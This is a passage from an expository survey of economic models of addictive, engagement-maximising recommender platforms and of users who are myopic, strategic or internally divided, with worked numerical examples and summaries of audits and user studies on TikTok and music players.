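Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model platforms that earn money from attention and choose how addictive to be. Making a service more addictive makes it less worth joining but makes each extra minute more rewarding for users who have joined. One motivation they give for this assumption is that a far-sighted self decides which platforms to join, while short-sighted selves decide how long to spend there. This resembles the division between System 2 and System 1.

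In one of their examples, a user who spends an amount of attention a on a service with addictiveness d gets a benefit of 1 − e^−(a − d), minus 0.5 for each unit of attention. If d is zero, she spends 0.69 units and ends up 0.15 better off. A platform with no competitors raises d to about 0.31. She then spends 1 unit and gains nothing overall, like the user on the verge of quitting in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

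Competition can make services less addictive, because a user with an alternative will not join a very addictive one. But it can also make them more addictive, because a platform can use addictiveness to take attention from its rivals. Ichihashi and Kim prove that taking attention from rivals matters more when attention is scarce. If the user in the example has only 0.5 units of attention, a single platform already gets all of it at d = 0 and has nothing to gain from addictiveness, so she ends up 0.14 better off. Two platforms would each set d at about 0.05 to win a larger share, and she would end up only 0.11 better off. This comparison assumes that a monopolist with nothing to gain from addictiveness will choose the version that is better for the user, but the assumption is unnecessary if making a service addictive costs money.

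A legal limit on total screen time can help in this model. With one platform, the right limit removes the incentive to be addictive. With several, a limit can reduce addictiveness, but the platforms still compete for shares of the permitted time. Users can't get the same result by setting their own limits, because no single user's limit changes how a platform designs its service.

Charging a fixed price instead of selling attention also removes a service's incentive to be addictive. But users do not necessarily benefit, because a monopolist can set a price that takes away everything they gain from the better service. Ichihashi and Kim find conditions under which users are better off when competing services are free and addictive than when they are good but charge a price.

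In their main model, Ichihashi and Kim assume that whatever holds attention lowers quality. They also analyse features that make a service both better and harder to leave, and find that competition always improves quality in that case. As with content manifolds, the result depends on whether what holds attention also benefits the user.

### Users who do not foresee the harm

The users in both models can stay away from a platform that would leave them worse off. Banchio and colleagues drop this protection for some users. In their model, a dominant platform and a smaller rival each choose how much harmful content to show, meaning content that lowers well-being but increases time spent. Rational users take the harm into account when they choose a platform, and naive users do not. ("Naive" here means failing to foresee harm, as in the work on self-control.)

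A monopolist shows a lot of harmful content if most users are naive, but little if most are rational, because rational users would otherwise leave. Rational users therefore protect naive ones on the same platform. If the rational users move to a rival, the dominant platform shows its remaining users as much harmful content as it can. The rational users gain little from moving. The dominant platform is no longer a real alternative for them, so the rival can increase its own harmful content until they are barely willing to stay.

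Weakening a dominant platform can harm users, and Banchio and colleagues find that it can't help them when few users are rational. Making more users aware of the harm reduces harmful content on both platforms, but may leave all users on the dominant one. These results are theoretical and come from a simplified model of a market.

### Long sessions without an inner conflict

Profit-seeking platforms can also leave fully rational users with no net benefit. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) studies a user who wants information to help her make a decision and can leave whenever she likes. The platform knows what she wants and controls what she learns and when. She can absorb information only at a limited rate, so the platform can offer frequent hints or rare, highly informative items, but not both.

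In Hébert and Zhong's example, the user must choose between two equally likely options. She gains 1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong. Waiting reduces her payoff by 2 per unit of time. The items she would choose for herself make her about 73% sure of the answer and leave her 0.24 better off than if she guessed immediately. The platform could instead offer rarer items that make her about 92% sure. She would wait more than three times as long on average, but she would still choose to wait because she would be 0.02 better off than if she guessed immediately. The platform can take away the rest of her gain by making the items even rarer and more informative. Hébert and Zhong prove that an engagement-maximising platform always does this in their main model, so the user is no better off than if she had received no information.

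This is a more extreme version of the tutorial problem, and it relies on the platform having almost complete control over the signals it sends. If the platform can send only certain kinds of signal, the user may keep some of the benefit. Hébert and Zhong find that she keeps all of it when her beliefs can change only gradually, without jumps. The result also depends on the user giving attention, not money, in exchange for information. If she could pay money, the platform would provide the information in the way she preferred.

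Users' patience can also affect when a platform reveals information. In the related model in *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024), the platform wants only to prolong engagement. If users discount the future more heavily than the platform does, it reveals some information gradually early on, which allows it to put off the rest.

Heavy use that brings little benefit is therefore not enough to show that a user's preferences are inconsistent. The explanations differ in what would help her. Hébert and Zhong's user wants the platform to deliver what she came for sooner, but given what it offers, she never stays longer than she means to, so a timer that closed the app would not help her. Kleinberg and colleagues' user would welcome a timer that closed the app when she had meant to stop.

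## How does this differ from myopia in games between users and algorithms?

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the feed stays the same whatever the user does. On most real platforms, what a person watches today affects what the software recommends tomorrow. Researchers who model this as a game between the user and the algorithm also divide users into short-sighted and far-sighted ones, using some of the same words, chiefly "myopic" and "naive". But a myopic user in these games is one who doesn't consider how her clicks will affect her later recommendations, and she need not have any inner conflict.

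### Looking ahead to later recommendations

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who sees a cat video on Instagram. She would enjoy it, but she likes many other kinds of video more and believes that watching it will fill her feed with cat videos. A naive user watches it anyway, while a strategic user may skip it to get better recommendations later.

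To state this formally, let Z be the recommended item, B the user's response to it (such as watching it, skipping it or clicking "like"), and U(B, Z) her payoff from that response. For each item, the naive user chooses the B that maximises

U(B, Z)

The strategic user considers a series of T recommendations together. She chooses a rule for responding to items, and she picks the rule that maximises the expected value of

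U(B₁, Z₁) + U(B₂, Z₂) + … + U(B_T, Z_T)

Both users have the same payoff function, U, but the strategic user also considers that her response to one item can change which items come next.

Suppose an app sends a user one video every evening. Watching a cat video leaves her 2 better off than doing something else, watching a science video leaves her 3 better off, and ignoring the video is worth 0. The app sends a cat video on the first evening. If she watches it, the app will send only cat videos from then on, and if she ignores it, the app will switch to science videos. Over ten evenings, watching the first video gives her 10 × 2 = 20 and ignoring it gives her 9 × 3 = 27. The naive user watches it because she considers only the first evening, while the strategic user ignores it because she considers all ten.

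The strategic user behaves differently from the naive one only if her horizon is long enough. Over two evenings, watching the first video beats ignoring it by 4 to 3. Over three, the two options are equal, and from four evenings on, ignoring it is better. As Cen and colleagues note, the strategic rule is the same as the naive one when T is 1, because there are no later recommendations to influence. The two rules also coincide if the algorithm doesn't respond to the user, because her choice tonight then can't change her later payoffs.

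A strategic user acts on what she believes about the algorithm, and the belief may be wrong. If she thinks the app tracks viewing time, she may watch less of a cat video. If she thinks it tracks only likes, she may watch it to the end without clicking "like". A naive user behaves the same way under any algorithm.

Two earlier papers make the same distinction between users but treat the future differently. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) divides time into two phases. In the first, the "cold start", the platform shows a new user varied content to learn her tastes. In the second, it recommends content based on what she consumed. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), the platform keeps updating its beliefs about the user, and a strategic user cares about the recommendations she will get once those beliefs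 have settled.

| Source | Short-sighted user | Far-sighted user | Weight on the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haupt and colleagues | "Myopic": maximises enjoyment during the cold start | Also considers the recommendations that follow | Depends on a discount factor |
| Cen and colleagues (2023) | "Naive": gives the best immediate response to each item | Maximises her long-run payoff | Only the long run counts |
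| Cen and colleagues (2024) | "Naive": gives the best immediate response to each item | Maximises the sum of T payoffs | All T steps count equally |

How much a user values future rewards matters if a platform tries to discourage strategic behaviour by waiting before it uses new data. A user who discounts the future would then have less reason to skip the cat video, because the reward for skipping it would come later. The strategic user in the 2023 model would still skip it. Cen and colleagues (2023) modelled users this way because they think people consider how platforms use their data but give little thought to when.

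### Myopia that reveals preferences

Myopia has opposite effects on revealed preference in the two literatures. In the games, a myopic user is the kind whose behaviour shows what she likes. Haupt and colleagues' model makes this precise. During the cold start, the user gains 1 from consuming an item she likes, loses 1 from consuming an item she doesn't like, and gets 0 from skipping. If she likes a fraction θ of the items of some type and consumes a fraction a of them, choosing the ones she likes first, her average payoff per item shown is

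2 × min(θ, a) − a

Suppose she likes 60% of dog videos. Watching 60% of them gives her 0.6. Watching 40% gives her 0.4 because she misses some she would have liked, and watching 80% also gives her 0.4 because she sits through some she dislikes. Her best immediate choice is to watch the share she likes, so a platform that infers her tastes directly from her viewing gets them right.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, by contrast, viewing is misleading because System 1 is myopic. Taking control away from System 1 would therefore make a user's behaviour more informative, whereas making a user in the games less myopic can make her behaviour less informative.

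The platform's mistakes also tend to go in different directions. A strategic user may skip a cat video she would have enjoyed, so the platform underestimates how much she likes cats. She may also click "like" on something she doesn't enjoy, to get more from the same creator. A divided user keeps watching cat videos after System 2 would have stopped, so the platform overestimates how much she wants them.

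Cen and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in a footnote. They define strategic behaviour in terms of how a user understands and communicates with the algorithm, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues study behaviour that results from conflicts within the user. The 2023 paper adds that inconsistent preferences are neither necessary nor sufficient for strategic behaviour.

### Four kinds of user

Whether a user's preferences are unified or divided is therefore a separate question from whether she uses her influence over the algorithm. The table applies both questions to the nightly video example.

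Suppose that for the divided users, cat videos have a moreishness of 0.5 and science videos have none. System 2 decides whether to open the app's video and wants only one video an evening. After a cat video, System 1 watches one more on average. The extra video has no value to System 2 and takes time worth 1, so opening a cat video is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to a divided user.

| | Does not use her influence | Uses her influence |
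|---|---|---|
| Unified preferences | Standard recommender user: watches one cat video every evening. Utility over ten evenings: 20 | Strategic user: ignores the first cat video, then watches one science video an evening. Utility: 27 |
| Divided preferences | Kleinberg and colleagues' user: watches two cat videos an evening on average. Utility: 10 | Shirali's user: ignores the first cat video, then watches one science video an evening. Utility: 27 |

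Most platforms assume they have the standard recommender user. She gets less than she could, but she wants every video when she watches it.

The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has a fixed feed, so she couldn't get science videos by ignoring cat videos. She looks ahead by forecasting her own behaviour instead. The standard user never needs to do this, because she can always stop.

If the feed did respond, and the divided user didn't realise it, she would still end up with 10 when she could have had 27. Cat videos are worth less to her than to the unified user, so she would gain 17 from learning to steer, compared with 7 for the unified user. She also has a reason to steer sooner, because over just two evenings, ignoring the first video gives her 3 and watching it gives her 2.

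The example probably makes steering look easier than it is, because it assumes that a single refusal changes the feed. An algorithm that maximises engagement could still gain by sending cat videos, since the divided user watches two after opening one but only one science video. The algorithm in Shirali's model accounts for both how often users refuse tempting content and how long they stay with it.

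The table also shows why inconsistent preferences are neither necessary nor sufficient for strategic behaviour. The strategic user skips the cat video without inner conflict, and Kleinberg and colleagues' user has inner conflict but doesn't try to influence the algorithm.

### Changing moods and the effort of holding back

Some users are harder to place in the table. Cen and colleagues (2023) describe a YouTube user who alternates between "junk" and "healthy" videos depending on her mood, and they connect this example with Kleinberg and colleagues' work. If the algorithm can represent her only as someone who loves one kind or the other, she may be better off keeping two accounts or using YouTube in only one mood. If it could recognise her mood and recommend videos to match, she could simply watch what she felt like watching.

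This treats the problem as one of missing information. A user in the mood for junk wants it without any inner conflict. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, however, the user's System 1 and System 2 can disagree about the same video at the same moment. An algorithm that detected System 1's appetite for junk and served it perfectly would keep her watching even longer past the point where System 2 would stop.

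Shirali allows for both changing moods and inner conflict. In one of his examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. When she is relaxing, she may be happy to listen to the singer for hours, and Shirali then treats her as a different type of user. While she is working, she consistently wants calm music, but the singer's songs hold her attention for longer. An algorithm that recognised she was at work would be able to infer that she wants calm music, but if it were designed to maximise engagement, playing the singer would still serve that goal better.

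The 2023 model also includes something a little like willpower. Cen and colleagues subtract a penalty from the strategic user's payoff for the effort of behaving strategically, and this penalty grows as her behaviour moves further from what a naive user would do. In the example of the nightly video, if ignoring the cat video carried a penalty of more than 7, the unified user would watch it and accept the cat videos that followed. The penalty resembles the effort of self-control in Fudenberg and Levine's model, but here the user weighs the effort as part of a single payoff, so she gives in only when holding back isn't worth it to her overall.

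### A reflective system can be short-sighted

System 2, the reflective part of a user, can still be short-sighted. In Shirali's model, it is fully rational but multiplies the value of a future reward by a discount factor, γ, for each recommendation it has to wait. Its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many recommendations it looks ahead. If γ is 0.9, the horizon is ten recommendations, and if γ is 0.25, it is about 1.3.

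Suppose the divided user in the example knows exactly how the algorithm works. With γ at 0.9, ignoring the first cat video is worth about 16.5 to System 2 and opening it is worth about 6.5, so she ignores it. With γ at 0.25, ignoring it is worth about 1 and opening it about 1.3, so she opens it and does the same every evening after that. She is impatient but not present-biased, because the discounting is constant. Shirali finds that each type of user can have a critical horizon, and that she gives in to the algorithm if her own horizon is shorter. The critical horizon depends on how much better her preferred content is.

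Shirali calls a user myopic if γ is below 1, so myopia is a matter of degree. The naive user, as Cen and colleagues define it, is the extreme case, where γ is 0 and the user gives no weight to later recommendations.

Kleinberg and colleagues measure the user's welfare by System 2's valuation of a session. Shirali also uses System 2's valuation of each item, but he adds up the rewards without discounting them when he measures how much a user loses by being short-sighted. By that standard, the user with γ at 0.25 loses 27 − 10 = 17 over the ten evenings, and another 2 with each evening after that, even though her choices maximise her own discounted sum.

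### Naive people and myopic platforms

A person can be naive about herself, in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense of not foreseeing her own lapses, but strategic towards the algorithm. For example, she may like science videos to train her feed, yet wrongly expect each evening that she will stop after one video. System 2 in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is the reverse, since it correctly forecasts that the user will watch for longer than it wants but does nothing to influence the feed.

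A user who is naive about herself can also be worse at steering. Suppose the divided user in the example has only two evenings left and wrongly believes she will stop after one cat video. She would expect 4 from watching the first video and 3 from ignoring it, so she would watch, but she would get only 2. She understands the algorithm but makes the wrong choice because she misjudges herself.

Researchers apply the same words to platforms and creators:

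- Haupt and colleagues call a platform naive if it assumes that users are myopic and takes their viewing at face value.
- In Shirali's model, an algorithm is myopic if it discounts future engagement, just as an impatient user discounts future rewards.
- Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, argue that most recommender systems are myopic because they optimise recommendations for one user at a time. Such a system ignores the effects on other users and on creators, which can in turn make later recommendations worse. If sending everyone to their favourite channel left a small channel with too few viewers to continue, for example, its fans would lose it.

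The last of these meanings concerns a system's scope as well as its time horizon. Boutilier and colleagues also say that creators may decide what to make strategically, semi-strategically or myopically. A myopic creator would presumably make whatever does best now, without considering how it affects their future audience. None of these uses implies that a platform or creator has both an impulsive and a reflective part.

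### When the meanings get confused

The two kinds of short-sightedness call for different remedies. Cen and colleagues (2024) mention tutorials that teach people how to "train" their social media algorithms. In the example, such a tutorial could teach the standard user that watching tonight's cat video leads to nine more, so she would skip it and raise her utility from 20 to 27.

A tutorial wouldn't help a divided user with a fixed feed, because she can't train it. If the feed responds to what she watches, a tutorial could help by giving System 2 a reason to refuse the first cat video. But it wouldn't make cat videos less moreish. If one started playing automatically, or a friend sent her one, System 1 would keep her watching for as long as before.

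Some people seem to understand an algorithm without being able to act on it. One TikTok user in Haupt and colleagues' survey thought the app kept recommending certain videos "because I almost always get sucked into watching them", which signaled to the algorithm that the user liked them. This example is only suggestive, since the same person mostly used the videos as background noise and may not have minded watching them.

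How much a tutorial helps a divided user probably also depends on what the algorithm tracks. System 2 may be able to withhold a like, but System 1 determines how long the user watches. If the algorithm relies on viewing time, a user who knows this could still send the wrong signal whenever she watches longer than she intended. Shirali's model excludes this problem by assuming that the algorithm learns about users only from whether they engage with an item, which System 2 controls, and not from how long they stay.

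The opposite mistake is to treat a strategic user as if she lacked self-control. A timer that closed the app after one video would do nothing for her, because she already stops when she wants to. She would benefit from an incognito mode, one of the changes Haupt and colleagues propose. It would let her watch the cat video without affecting her recommendations, which in the example would raise her utility from 27 to 29. An incognito mode wouldn't help a divided user stop watching.

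Platforms can make a similar mistake when they interpret their data. Cen and colleagues (2023) recommend designing "trustworthy" algorithms, which give users no reason to behave strategically and guarantee them a minimum payoff when they behave naively. Users can then respond to each item as they like, and the platform gets more reliable data about their preferences. This works if each user has a single set of preferences. A divided user who stopped behaving strategically would still watch extra cat videos, and the platform would still count them as videos she wanted.

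## When can the algorithm be treated as fixed?

In the nightly video example, looking ahead helps only because the app reacts to what the user watches. An algorithm is responsive if its later recommendations depend on what she does now. She can treat it as fixed if nothing she does noticeably changes what she sees. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a fixed algorithm, while models of games between users and algorithms use a responsive one. Either assumption can be reasonable for the same app, depending on the time period or the user.

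### What the platform assumes about the user

Platforms usually assume that a user's reaction to a recommendation depends on her and on the item, but not on the algorithm that chose it. Cen and colleagues (2023) call such behaviour exogenous. If the assumption holds, a skipped video is evidence of her taste in videos, and data from one algorithm will predict her behaviour under another.

If the algorithm can't be treated as fixed, tests of a new one can mislead. Cen and colleagues (2024) describe a platform that tries a new algorithm, sees more clicks, and would normally adopt it. But users may like the new suggestions less and be clicking "like" more often to push the algorithm towards something better.

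A user's behaviour can be exogenous even when the algorithm responds to it. In the nightly example, the naive user's behaviour is exogenous because she watches any video she enjoys.

Exogeneity can also fail when the algorithm is fixed. The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model takes the feed as given, but her reaction to an item depends on the rest of the feed. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and she has just watched a video that doesn't appeal to System 1 but still wants more. If p is 0.75 she stays, because continuing is worth 1 to her on average. If p is 0.9 she leaves, because continuing is worth −5 on average. The video and her interest in it are the same in both cases. So if users behave differently under different algorithms, the platform can't conclude from this that they are trying to influence it.

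### Leaving a feed or changing it

A user who dislikes how a feed affects her can use it less or, if the algorithm responds to her behavior, act to change what it shows her.

Some recent work on users who react to recommenders concerns the first kind of response. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. Each time she clicks on a recommended article, her next opinion is a weighted average of her innate opinion, her current opinion and the article's position. If she doesn't click, the average leaves out the article, and her opinion moves back towards her innate one.

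For example, suppose she starts out firmly against a bill, at −1, and the platform keeps recommending articles in favour of it, at 1. Her innate opinion has a weight of 0.4, her current opinion 0.2 and the article 0.4. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at 0, halfway between the two positions. If she then stops clicking, it returns to −1. A "reactive" user in this model clicks less once her opinion has moved further than she will tolerate.

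*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a later model with a social network, in which the user lowers her probability of clicking each time she has drifted too far. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her own, that probability falls to zero in the long run. The platform still affects her indirectly, because her friends keep clicking and their opinions influence hers.

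In both papers' proofs, the platform repeats the same recommendation whatever the user does. Clicking less protects her opinion but doesn't bring her better articles. She is in the same position as Kleinberg and colleagues' user, who can only leave or stay away. A user who ignores a cat video to get science videos is instead trying to change what the platform recommends, though the platform would record a refusal in both cases.

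### The case for a fixed algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues keep p, q and v constant mainly because sessions are short compared with the supply of suitable content. Items at the top of a ranking may differ from those further down, but in a short session the user won't get far enough down to notice.

This argument covers the risk that the platform runs out of good items, but not learning. A platform with millions of suitable videos could still change its selection after showing the first three.

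The user in the model also needs to estimate what a visit is worth to her, which may be fairly easy even with a responsive algorithm. If her habits are stable and the feed has already adapted to them, p, q and v will be roughly the same every evening. Her estimate will then be accurate, and the model will describe her sessions well, even though the feed would change if her habits did.

The user may also have little reason to influence an algorithm that reacts slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study a learner that repeatedly interacts with someone who may mislead it now for the sake of better treatment later. They suppose that the learner waits D rounds before using what it observes. If each round is worth at most 1 to the other party and she has a discount factor of γ, then everything from D rounds ahead onwards is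 worth at most

γᴰ/(1 − γ)

to her today. She will never give up more than this amount now to influence the learner. Haghtalab and colleagues show that she gives up at most ε per round if the delay is at least

D = T × ln(T/ε), rounded up

where T is her effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The table shows the delay that keeps her within 0.1 of her best immediate response.

| Discount factor (γ) | Effective horizon | Sufficient delay |
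|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 rounds | 4 rounds |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 47 rounds |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 691 rounds |

The nightly video example is similar. Suppose the app runs indefinitely and the unified user has a γ of 0.9. If she ignores the first cat video, she loses 2 tonight but gains 1 every evening once the app switches to science videos. If it switches the next evening, the gain is worth 9 to her today, so she ignores the cat video. Now suppose the app still judges her by her first response but keeps sending cat videos before acting on that response. If the science videos would start sixteen evenings later, the gain is worth only about 1.9, so she watches the cat video as if the algorithm were fixed.

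A slow algorithm still changes, so the result concerns the user's incentives, not what she eventually sees. The result also depends on discounting, so a delay would not deter the strategic user in Cen and colleagues' 2023 model. Haghtalab and colleagues interpret γ as the user's doubt about whether she will still be there later, or as present bias, although a constant γ would not make her reverse her plans.

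Waiting also hurts the learner, because it has to act on old information. Haghtalab and colleagues apply their results to security patrols, pricing and classifying people who may game the criteria, but not to recommender systems. A video app that ignored each new user's first 47 reactions would probably lose many of those users.

### How quickly do real feeds respond?

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok's feed strongly amplified the interests of automated accounts within about 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of browsing. Even in the strongest cases, about a third of the videos did not match the account's interests.

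Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether users can reverse the process. In each run, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The researchers then copied its feed history into four new accounts, so that any differences between the four would come from what each did afterwards.

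Two of the copies skipped all of the next 200 videos. The other two watched the videos on the topic but marked each one "Not Interested". For a final 200 videos, one copy from each pair went back to watching the topic, while the other continued as before. Kaplan and colleagues did this five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting.

Both skipping and the "Not Interested" button reduced content on the topic, and the button was usually more effective. It worked even though the accounts that used it had watched the videos first, which suggests that an explicit refusal can outweigh viewing time. But users may not find the button, because TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

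When accounts resumed watching the topic, it often came to dominate their feeds again, especially if it was cooking or fitness. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. It shows that a user who has changed her feed can't count on it staying changed if she starts watching the topic again. It doesn't show that the feed ignores requests, because these accounts had also stopped objecting to the topic.

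These figures may soon be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests of this kind and found that the earlier results were hard to reproduce and held only for a short time. Still, the evidence suggests TikTok's feed changes over hours of use, not months. Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption is therefore a fair approximation for a five-video session, but it could fail within a few days for someone who watches for an hour every evening.

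### Do people act as if the algorithm responds?

A responsive feed gives people a reason to behave strategically, but they may not notice or care. Cen and colleagues (2024) tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extremely unusual.

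Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions, and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The experiment had a 3-by-2 design, which means that it combined three versions of one instruction with two versions of another:

- At the start, half the participants read that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that the study would use their behaviour to learn what people in general like.
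- Before the second session, a third of the participants read that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes. Another third read the same about listening time, and the rest received no information about what it tracked.

The player in fact chose every song in these sessions at random, so any differences between the groups had to come from what participants believed. The table compares behaviour in the second session.

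| Behaviour | Likes count more, compared with no information | Listening time counts more, compared with no information | Expecting recommendations, compared with not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Skips within five seconds | No clear difference | No clear difference | 3.0 more |
| Clicks on other controls, such as pause | No clear difference | No clear difference | 6.9 more |
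| Average listening time per song | No clear difference | No clear difference | Shorter |
| Variation in listening time | Slightly lower, not significant | Slightly higher, not significant | Lower |

Participants who read that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those who read that listening time did. The results for listening time itself were much weaker. Cen and colleagues had expected people who thought it mattered to stay longer on songs they wanted more of and less on the others, which would increase the variation. The variation did go up, but with a p-value of 0.06, and it was not significant after they corrected for making several comparisons. (Their discussion later describes a change in the variation as significant, which conflicts with their own results.)

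People therefore seem more willing to send signals by pressing buttons than by changing how they spend their time. Buttons are also easier for a divided user to control.

### Were participants just doing what the researchers wanted?

Cen and colleagues give three reasons to think that their results are not explained by participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see and acting accordingly. First, participants saw only one version of the opening instruction, which didn't say which actions the algorithm tracked, but expecting recommendations still changed all five kinds of behaviour. Second, people who read about listening time gave fewer likes, although their instructions did not mention likes. Third, age groups responded differently to the prospect of recommendations, with participants under 35 mainly skipping more songs and older participants mainly giving more ratings and using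 the other controls more.

The first reason seems the strongest. The second is weaker, because participants who read that listening time counts for more may infer that likes count for less, even if they only want to be helpful.

One result fits the strategic explanation poorly. A strategic user should care what the algorithm tracks only if it will choose something for her later, but the effect of telling participants what it tracks did not clearly depend on whether they expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues suggest that people brought habits from services such as Spotify, where their behaviour does have consequences. Another plausible explanation is that some participants simply wanted to give the algorithm the data it needed. The effect of expecting recommendations is better evidence that participants looked ahead. It was larger among people who used music services more than once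 a week (4.7 extra ratings, against 1.5 for the others), who presumably had more to gain from good recommendations.

### What people report about their own feeds

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These percentages are rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping for more punk.

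Haupt and colleagues found something similar when they surveyed 100 American TikTok users in the winter of 2022–23. Nearly 60% did something to curate their feeds. For example, 21% deliberately watched what they wanted to see more of, and 17% used likes, follows and similar signals. About 30% said they would behave differently in a private mode that had no effect on their recommendations. Some of them would watch videos that they currently avoid because they don't want similar ones in their feeds.

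Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample represents all users. Haupt and colleagues' respondents, for example, were older than typical TikTok users. Still, the surveys make it hard to claim that people generally take their feeds as given. They don't show whether users' efforts worked, and Cen and colleagues leave open whether behaving strategically makes users better off.

### Who moves first?

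In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a course of action, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. The leader chooses with that response in mind. In Haupt and colleagues' model and in Cen and colleagues' 2023 model, the platform is the leader. It commits to a rule for turning behaviour into recommendations, and the user then decides how to behave.

"Fixed" can therefore refer to the rule or to the recommendations. The follower takes the rule as given because nothing she does will change it, but the recommendations she gets still depend on her behaviour.

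Haupt and colleagues show what can go wrong even if the platform wants exactly what its users want. One of their examples has two groups of users and three types of video: football, dogs and chess. The majority like all football videos and no chess, and the minority like 80% of chess videos and no football. Everyone likes 80% of dog videos. A new user first sees equal amounts of each type, and the platform then recommends only one. This second phase matters twice as much to users as the first. The platform naively takes the initial viewing at face value.

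The platform recommends chess to anyone who has watched any chess, or who has watched neither football nor dogs. Everyone else gets football. A chess fan who watches dog videos might by chance watch a dog video and no chess, and then get football. If she watched only what she liked, this would happen about 18% of the time. Being stuck with football would reduce her enjoyment by 1.6, so her expected loss would be about 0.29. Skipping all dog videos removes the risk and reduces her enjoyment by only 0.27, so she skips them.

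In the equilibrium that Haupt and colleagues describe, members of the minority exaggerate how different they are from the majority. They avoid mainstream videos they like and watch every video of their own group's type, including those they dislike. The example supports the avoidance better than the extra watching. Under the platform's rule, a chess fan who skips football and dogs will get chess anyway, so she gains nothing by sitting through chess videos she dislikes. Watching them could help only if she also watched dog videos. However, some survey respondents did report interacting with videos of the right type even if they didn't love them.

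The majority have no reason to change their behaviour in this example, so the burden falls on the minority. Haupt and colleagues also prove that, when there are two groups, a user is at least as well off if the others in her group stop distorting their viewing. If chess fans avoid dog videos, the platform infers that chess fans dislike dogs, which makes it harder for a chess fan who watches what she likes to get the right recommendations.

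A platform that anticipated users' strategic behaviour would do at least as well for them on average. This is the true Stackelberg solution. The harm in the example comes from the platform's mistaken belief that behaviour is exogenous. To correct the mistake, the platform would need to know what users really like, but most of its data comes from people who may already be behaving strategically.

### Speed can reverse the order

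Either the platform or its users can lead. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of moves depends on how often each side adapts, with the slower side leading. In their spam example, if a filter stays the same for months, spammers can study it and write emails to get past it, so the filter leads and the spammers follow. But if the filter updates every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead. Today's filter hardly matters to them, because they have to choose emails that will do well against the filter that develops in response.

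Some ride-hailing drivers have taken advantage of the way the pricing algorithm responds to their behavior. They coordinated to log off together, waited for the app to detect a shortage and raise its prices, and then logged back on.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two sides that repeatedly adapt to each other reach the outcome of a game in which the slower side moves first. In one standard kind of prediction problem, both sides prefer that the users move first. These results concern a whole population of users facing one model, so they apply only loosely to one person and her feed. But TikTok's feed adapts within hours, and a person's viewing habits probably change more slowly, so she would move first. The user also moves first in Shirali's model of the divided user.

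### One user or many?

A user's influence also depends on whose recommendations she wants to change. Her own feed depends heavily on her history, but one person's clicks hardly affect the patterns across millions of users that determine other people's feeds. Haupt and colleagues likewise assume that a single user who changes her behaviour does not alter what the platform infers about the population.

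Groups can have more influence. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models a recommender that predicts each person's tastes from those of similar people. Because it has limited data, it keeps only the strongest patterns. If a minority's tastes form a weak pattern, the recommender drops that pattern and shows the minority what the majority likes. Members of the majority can help by deliberately engaging with something the minority likes. They need to do this enough for the recommender to keep the pattern, but not so much that it starts to misclassify them as members of the minority.

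Fedorova and colleagues also simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people record and rate books. They trained a recommender on the original data and on versions in which a large group of mainstream readers had added niche books to their shelves. The campaign significantly improved recommendations for readers of those niche books and had very little effect on overall accuracy. In a separate survey of 100 users, 32 said they had at some point interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

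The group can be small if its members choose their actions well. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who promote a song by inserting it at chosen points in their playlists. With only 60 playlists, they could get the song recommended at up to 25 times its frequency in the training data. A version of the paper in the thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get a song up to 40 times as many recommendations as similarly rare songs. A few users could own 60 playlists between them, so a single user's influence may not always be negligible when the target is obscure enough.

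### Testing a particular case

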